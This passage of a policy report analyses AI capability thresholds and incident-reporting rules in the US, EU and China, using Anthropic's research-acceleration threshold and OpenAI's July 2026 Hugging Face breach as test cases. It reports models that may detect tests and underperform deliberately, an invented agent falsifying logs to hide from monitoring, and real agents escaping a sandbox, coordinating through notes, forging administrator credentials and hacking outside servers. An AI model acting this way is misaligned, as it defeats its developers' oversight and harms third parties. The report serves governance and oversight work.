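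Adding more tasks does not reduce systematic errors, which are probably the bigger problem. Alder's score rose from 38% in February to 61% in April because a customer had given it better tools. Testing it on 10,000 tasks in February would have made the score more precise, but the score would still have understated Alder's capability. Only seven of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

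Tests also become too easy. A developer can often rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model fails at something simpler, such as the first stages of a laboratory protocol. Once the model passes nearly all the simpler tasks, the developer can no longer rule out the ability this way, although passing them does not prove that the model has it. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated like this, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

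Companies then rely on weaker evidence, such as asking their staff how much the models help. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was too small and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

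Models may also recognise when they are being tested, and some have said they suspected it. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. A model that deliberately underperformed in a capability test could stay below a threshold indefinitely, although suspecting a test doesn't show that a model would do this. Comparing a model's test scores with its performance in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test, would be a partial check.

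### Early-warning lines

Since tests are imprecise and models improve between them, a government should want to be told before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 included an informal margin below the threshold. The company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but outsiders could not check what distance was sufficient.

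A numerical margin has to allow for measurement error and for progress before the next test. With a standard error of 5 points, Alder's developer might allow 10 points for error. If scores have been rising by 4 points a month and the developer tests every three months, it needs another 12 points for progress. The early-warning line is then 50 − 10 − 12 = 28%. Alder's score of 38% in February would have triggered an early notice, two months before the customer's tools raised its score past the threshold.

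An early-warning line will produce false alarms, because some models will pass 28% and never get near 50%. These are tolerable if the developer only has to send a short notice and repeat the test. They would be much less tolerable if crossing the line delayed a release, and developers would press for a higher line.

Other industries set two limits with different consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company exceeding an AI risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, without necessarily having to stop the project. Capability can also have two thresholds, where passing the lower one would require a notification and passing the upper one would require safeguards that the authority has examined.

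### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In November 2026 a leading developer announced that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research because AI that speeds up AI development could create other dangers, such as help with weapons, faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Under the policy, one way for a developer to reach this threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. The other is for the developer to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which better methods and more computing power together produce a ninefold gain each year. At double the rate, one year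 would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough calculation. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better methods, so if training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If time and computing power matter equally, researchers have to work roughly four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). A threshold of "researchers work twice as fast" would therefore be reached much earlier than Anthropic's, although the two sound alike.

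According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy had a separate, earlier threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The February 2026 version replaced it and the threshold above it with a single one based on the doubling. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition after readers questioned the wording. The company concedes in the current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, and events soon showed that one would have been useful.

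| Date in 2026 | Document | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before |
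| 9 November | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

The August figure was closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's statement that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public report differed from a private version to which METR had access. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold.

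METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The disagreement was over a difference far smaller than the measurement error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for October was again about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

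Anthropic ultimately based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. There is good reason to allow this, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the company has done the research that produced it, so a company that waited for observed results would always report late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation unless they see the forecast. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, and Zinner notes that it had made METR withhold forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

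METR's staff had confidential access to Anthropic's data, so they were among the first outsiders to learn how close the company was to the threshold. The public heard on 5 November, when AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave its own determination four days later in a document for prospective shareholders. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

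That document went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors and has no particular duty to judge whether AI research is getting out of control. Anthropic had started the process on 26 October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. If it had not been preparing to sell shares, it would have had no reason to amend a prospectus and might not have disclosed the news until its next risk report. Anthropic may have spoken privately with officials earlier, but none of the documents in the table was a notification to an AI safety authority.

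If companies had to notify the authority whenever the plausible range included the threshold, Anthropic would have reported in August, almost three months before the determination. The authority would have needed the private estimate, the reasons for doubting it and the company's forecasts. Anthropic's reason for keeping those figures from the public would apply less strongly to the authority, which isn't a competitor, provided that officials could keep them secret.

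### Who should set the thresholds

Developers have set nearly all existing thresholds, because they understand the models and were willing to start before governments did. Developers can also change these thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February revision dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories, and Williams and Freund note that the policy doesn't explain why. A government that relied on the company's thresholds to learn of a model with nuclear weapons skills would have lost that warning and had no say in the decision.

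The consequences of reaching a threshold affect how willing a company is to admit reaching it. Anthropic's old policy required it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company came to believe that this gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. It has dropped the commitment, partly because competitors had made no equivalent one. Williams and Freund were worried at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Governments should keep the duty to notify separate from any decision to stop a project, so that a company can report a doubtful result without automatically halting its work.

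Standards bodies could write common test procedures and revise them faster than a legislature can. Anthropic suggests that such bodies and independent auditors review safety arguments until regulation is in place, and that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. But experts on a standards committee have no mandate to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice for making that decision. Regulators can also use intelligence on potential attackers, which companies lack.

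Some developers now want legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A company that already does much of this would gain if its competitors had to do it too, though the proposal could still be right.

Governments and companies tried to agree on thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these in terms of capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how a model was deployed. Governments said they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without mitigation.

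The companies have only partly kept their promise. Four more signed later, bringing the total to 20, but by December 2025 METR counted only 12 published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The commitment on thresholds required companies to set them, but not to report when a model exceeded one. Governments have made less progress on their half. The EU and California have put thresholds into law or official guidance, but both let the developer choose the level.

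A joint threshold would keep companies from moving to the most lenient country. Anthropic also recommends that governments harmonise their standards of evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from China, Europe and elsewhere, calls for capability thresholds set before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable. Many governments are not ready for this, as fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the report had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

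States could start by agreeing on a baseline year, a set of tests and a rule for borderline scores in one domain, without first agreeing on an acceptable number of deaths. Biological weapons are the obvious candidate because companies' definitions are already similar. National regulators would set the level at which a notification is due, and a standards body would replace the tests as they became too easy. Developers could add stricter thresholds of their own but could no longer remove the shared ones.

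## Defining the events that must be reported

A developer files an incident report because something has happened, unlike a threshold notification, which follows from a test result. The law has to describe that event before anyone has seen it. By December 2026, reporting duties were in force in California, the European Union and China. Those in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has published definitions, but they are not binding on companies.

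| Rule and start date | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Same | Same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, with the same 24-hour rule | $1 million, then $3 million |
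| Illinois SB 315, January 2027 | Same | Same | 72 hours from reasonable belief, with the same 24-hour rule | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models, August 2025 | Model providers | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, December 2027 | System providers | "Serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days | Set by member states |
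| China, generative AI services, August 2023 | Providers of public services | Illegal content and illegal use | No fixed number of days | Set by other laws |
| China, network incidents, November 2025 | Network operators | Incidents above a severity level | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Set by other laws |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Developers and evaluators of agents | "Control incidents" and near misses | None that binds | None |

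### Critical safety incidents in three American states

The definitions in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are the same, and Illinois copied them. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
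- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property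 damage.

These definitions have some odd results. If an agent built on Alder, the invented model from earlier, escaped its developer's control and bruised a warehouse worker with a robot arm, the developer would have to report it. If the agent instead wiped the records of several hospital suppliers and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the developer probably would not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

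The theft of a model's weights is not reportable under these definitions until someone is hurt, whereas US laboratories must report a missing pathogen immediately. By then, it may be impossible to trace the injury to the theft. California's rules protecting employees who raise concerns use a wider definition, quoted by FindLaw, which also counts a theft that leads to damage to or loss of property. However, a developer's reporting duty depends on the narrower definition.

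California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. If a developer learns more after filing, it may send an amended report but does not have to. Amendments are also optional in New York and Illinois, so an office could receive a two-sentence report in the first week and nothing afterwards.

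The state penalties are also small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for later violations. In all three states, the fines apply only to large developers. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's 3% cap would be $300 million.

New York's law was much broader when it passed in 2025. It covered the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting without a user's request. Any of these was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the governor signed the Act in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and aligned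 New York with California. The amended law kept New York's shorter reporting deadline but dropped most of the events that would have given early warning. This fits the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit may help the law survive a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents with less powerful foundation models. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026. Its incident reporting requirements take effect in the first of two waves, and its requirements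 for a safety framework and yearly independent audits follow in January 2028.

All three laws let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state has designated it as at least roughly as strict. Even a federal guidance document can qualify. A developer that chose to follow such a document would violate state law by failing to meet it, so voluntary federal definitions could become enforceable, although only for companies that opted in.

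### Serious incidents in the European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
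- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than the American one. The $900 million attack on hospital suppliers would qualify as serious harm to property. A recruitment assistant that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity might qualify under the rights category, which has no minimum number of victims. The word "indirectly" also covers cases where a person acts on a model's output, such as when a nurse gives the wrong dose because a chatbot miscalculated it.

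Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay. But the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to the companies that make the underlying models. If the nurse used an app that another company had built on Alder, the hospital and the app company would probably know about the wrong dose long before Alder's developer did. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days or specify how hard the developer has to look for incidents.

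The EU's Code of Practice fills in some of these details for companies that have signed it. They send a first report within a period that depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

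The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It also describes the chain of events, the root cause, and any related pattern it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

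The updates are the best part of the Code, because early reports are often wrong. The order of the deadlines is harder to defend. A company has five times as long to report a death as a power failure, presumably because a power failure may still be spreading. But a death caused by a pathogen or a faulty medical model may also be the first of many. California's test of imminent danger handles such cases better, at least in principle.

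The five-day deadline also has an uncertain legal basis. Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that a theft of weights that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign still has the duty in Article 55 but can propose its own way of meeting it.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets credit, to report serious incidents. They generally have 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may send an incomplete report first. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts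 and toys. Until then the duty has no practical effect, because no system is legally high-risk yet. App companies are often the first to learn of harm, so the EU will probably miss many reports during the delay that model developers could not supply.

### Illegal use and network incidents in China

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public. If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting that content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds a user using the service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or suspend the user, keep the records and report the activity too.

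This duty goes further than any of the Western ones in one respect. When Alder's developer suspended two accounts whose holders kept asking how to evade checks on DNA orders, American and European incident rules did not require it to tell anyone. A Chinese provider would have to report such users if their conduct was illegal. However, the measures do not separate severe dangers from minor offences, and illegal content in China includes much political speech, so a report about a possible weapon could easily be lost among reports about censored topics.

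A second set of rules, in force since November 2025, covers network security incidents whatever their cause. Operators grade an incident on a four-level scale and must report it if it reaches the second-lowest level. A leak of more than a million people's personal data reaches that level, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four. They send a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

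Four hours is very short, but it is workable mainly because the level depends on things an operator can count. The rules would cover an AI agent knocking out a payment network, but not a laboratory test showing that a model can plan virology work. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommended that China require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make developers maintain safety policies. They argue that such policies would fit into the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing four-phase emergency system.

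### Control incidents in US federal guidance

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian network protection) published definitions designed for AI agents. Under their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an agent causes a control incident when its uninstructed actions are significant and undermine the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limits can be implicit, so the operator does not need to have written down every forbidden action. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

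A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, it would be a near miss if one of Alder's agents found a password for a live ordering system and started to log in, but a filter blocked it. If the agent logged in and placed an order, it would have compromised the limits of its task, and the event would be a control incident if the action was significant.

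The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines as an event that jeopardises information or an information system, or that violates security policies or the law. A computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instruction. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery may cause a control incident without attacking any computer. A company that relied on its cybersecurity team's existing checklist could miss these cases.

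"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If someone hides a command in a web page and Alder's agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, so it is not primarily a control incident. The distinction helps with later analysis, because a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its task by itself need different fixes. But it is a poor test for whether to report, since engineers may need weeks to work out which happened. The 30-second rule for automated vehicles avoids this problem because it applies regardless of cause.

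Three of the guidance's ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance also recommends a channel through which outsiders can tell the company about incidents. All of this is voluntary. gHale (2026) explains in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is aimed especially at models that have not been released or that run with reduced safeguards. The agencies left severity scores for future work, so for now each company decides what "significant" means.

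### Harm done or harm risked

The state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, which undermines even their fastest deadline. A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under three of the four descriptions of a critical safety incident, somebody has already suffered harm. Suppose Alder's developer discovers that a customer has used the model to make a toxin and plans to release it tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one, so on a literal reading the 24-hour duty does not apply. Any responsible company would call the police anyway, but a reporting law should not rely on voluntary reports.

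A trigger based on risk would cover the toxin, the stolen weights and the cancelled chemical order. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that takes this approach. It would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor described it as a way to catch problems early and sound the alarm.

The usual objection is that there would be too many reports, and it has some merit for agents. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 oversteps a limit, it will have 10 such events a day, or about 3,650 a year. Most will be trivial, such as an agent opening a folder it was told to leave alone. A regulator could not investigate each one, and the company would waste its engineers' time writing them up.

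Treating serious and minor events separately, as the US order on automated vehicle crashes does, would solve most of this. A developer could file an individual report when an agent reached a system outside the company, when someone copied model weights, or when a safeguard for a dangerous capability failed. For all other events, it would send only counts and short descriptions every quarter. There would probably be few enough individual reports for officials to read them all in full, and a sudden rise in minor events would be a reason to ask questions.

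### A list or a general clause

A list helps companies know what they have to report, but the people who write it have to foresee what will go wrong. For example, the fourth description in the state laws covers a model that deceives its developer, because researchers had worried about deception for years. An agent that leaves its test environment through a network port somebody forgot to close may be just as dangerous, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Without deception, the developer would have to report the escape only if it led to injury or catastrophic harm.

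General clauses cover such cases. Ortega proposes that a developer report any event that weakens a claim in its safety case, which would cover the open port if the developer had claimed that its test environment was sealed. The federal definition would cover it too. But both rely on an engineer to judge whether a claim is now weaker or an action was "significant", and a company that would rather not report will usually find a reason to wait, as carmakers did with defects.

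The existing lists aren't very precise either. New York and Illinois do not define "loss of control", and a model's deception counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A developer could plausibly describe the same event as a loss of control or as a software fault. The lists therefore don't always provide the certainty that is supposed to justify their gaps.

The better design is a list of observable events followed by a general clause for anything comparably serious. The list would make clear whether most incidents must be reported, and the general clause would make it riskier for a company to stay silent about a new kind of incident. The nuclear rule on plant behaviour that operators do not understand is similar to the general clause.

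The list also needs to be easy to change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The same reasoning applies to incident definitions. New York can update its list more easily because its new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The reporting section of California's law gives its emergency office no comparable power, so only the Legislature could change the four descriptions.

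### Tests and internal use

Developers often discover dangerous behaviour before release, so a rule that covered only released models would miss much of what a state needs to know. The American state laws also cover unreleased models. Under them, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, and the report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

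The exemption for tests applies only to the description based on deception, and only when the test was designed to elicit the behaviour. This is sensible because safety researchers deliberately try to provoke deception, and if every success had to be reported, a company could reduce its reports by testing less.

The exemption is harder to apply when a test is designed to elicit something other than deception. Suppose Alder's developer tests whether the model can break into a practice network, and Alder falsifies the activity log so that the monitoring software detects nothing. Because the test was meant to elicit hacking, the deception should count if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer might reply that any good hacker hides its tracks, so the test invited the deception. A clearer rule would exempt only what the written test plan describes. It would also require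 a report of any test that affects a real system, even if the plan described those effects.

The EU's position is less certain because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, yet providers of systemic-risk models are also supposed to manage risks throughout development. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

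China's measures on generative AI do not apply to companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public, so they do not cover internal tests. The US federal guidance instead concentrates on training and evaluation. Its coverage is the best of the group for a government that wants early warning, but the guidance has no legal force.

### When the clock starts

A short deadline achieves little if the company can choose when it begins. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. It is unclear whether discovery occurs when an engineer sees the evidence or when the company's lawyers agree that the event meets the definition.

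Suppose a robot controlled by an Alder agent breaks a warehouse worker's leg on day 0. On day 2 the warehouse operator tells the developer that Alder was running the robot. On day 5 an engineer finds a log showing that the agent overrode a command to stop. On day 25 the developer concludes from an internal inquiry that it had lost control of the model.

In Illinois the report is due on day 8, because the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California it is due on day 20 if "discovery" means the engineer's finding, or day 40 if it means the inquiry's conclusion. Under the EU's Code it is due on day 17, because the developer knew on day 2 that its model was involved. This assumes the broken leg counts as serious harm to health.

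New York's reporting deadline is ambiguous in a way that Illinois's is not. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from the point of reasonable belief, without specifying that the earlier date applies. The legislature presumably intended the earlier date, which would make the report due on day 8, but a company could argue for day 28, three days after its inquiry ended.

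A reporting deadline can allow long delays if it starts only when the company reaches its own conclusion about an incident. According to Merken and Scarcella, a US company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors. The four days don't begin until the company has made that determination, so a two-month inquiry delays disclosure by two months.

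The Illinois test is the best of these because it depends on what the developer knew, and the developer can't delay meeting it by avoiding a formal conclusion. It leaves open whose knowledge counts. An outside contractor who reads customer complaints may see the warehouse's message days before any engineer does. The law could settle this by treating a message to the company's published incident address as received by the company.

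If the reporting clock starts early, many first reports will be incomplete and some will be wrong. The first report should therefore be short, much like California's, and updates should be compulsory, as in the EU's Code. A developer that reports a suspected loss of control on day 8 and finds on day 25 that the robot had a faulty brake should be able to withdraw the report without penalty.

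## Testing the definitions on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, without any human telling them to. The agents ran on OpenAI models that the company was testing in-house. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of the breach, and lawyers and officials have disagreed about whether the company had to report it.

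### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet, and the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, which did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere.

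| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices both this and the notes |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator rights over the server |
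| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it tells Hugging Face that its models may be responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used four accounts belonging to other people on four other services, according to a 28 July update to OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

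OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, after the security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page report the same day. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices and gives 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a narrower request, for 7 to 13 July only. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the warning signs. The outside team studied how the agents behaved, and OpenAI is still reviewing for itself why the early signs did not lead to an earlier response.

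### California's answer

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the breach reportable under SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader bill he vetoed.

The state's answer is defensible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition element by element a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, has three elements:

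- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. They may simply have used every means available.
- **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This element is arguably met. ExploitGym tests hacking inside a controlled environment, and nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company.
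- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

OpenAI's August reports strengthen the case for a duty to report. The agents had forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own servers, which is arguably a deceptive technique against the developer. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that models are now capable enough for loss-of-control incidents. A lawyer for the state could cite both points. But they became public five weeks after the disclosure, which illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law: officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or higher risk, so the duty to report should not depend on the answer.

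The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois would have made no difference here, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within two days of the alert on 19 July.

The definition would have mattered more in June. Suppose the law had covered any case in which agents broke out of a test environment, and the clock had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found the message board. A 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. A state office could hardly have stopped the test based on a short report. But someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to approve the report, which might have alerted the leaders responsible for incident response, who did not yet know how significant the message board was.

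### Why the next breach may not count in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. The breach killed or injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, add that it arguably caused neither a breach of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, so a company can't easily tell how much damage to a computer system amounts to serious harm to property. The Code of Practice is clearer, giving signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

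Even if the breach was reportable, as Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude, a slightly different one might not be. These agents took another company's code and data, so it can at least be argued that they harmed property. If Hugging Face had blocked them at the first attempt, OpenAI's controls would have failed just as badly, but nobody would have suffered any of the harms on the EU's list.

Whether the Act covers an incident can also depend on whether the model has been released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, was on the market. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have relied on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Developers should have to tell the regulator about an escaped model even if they think that exclusion applies.

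Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the notification insufficient and opened an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the investigation also covers Anthropic and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

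A company that reports a doubtful case invites questions that a competitor that stays silent avoids, at least for a while. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Commission's template for incidents with systemic-risk models and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

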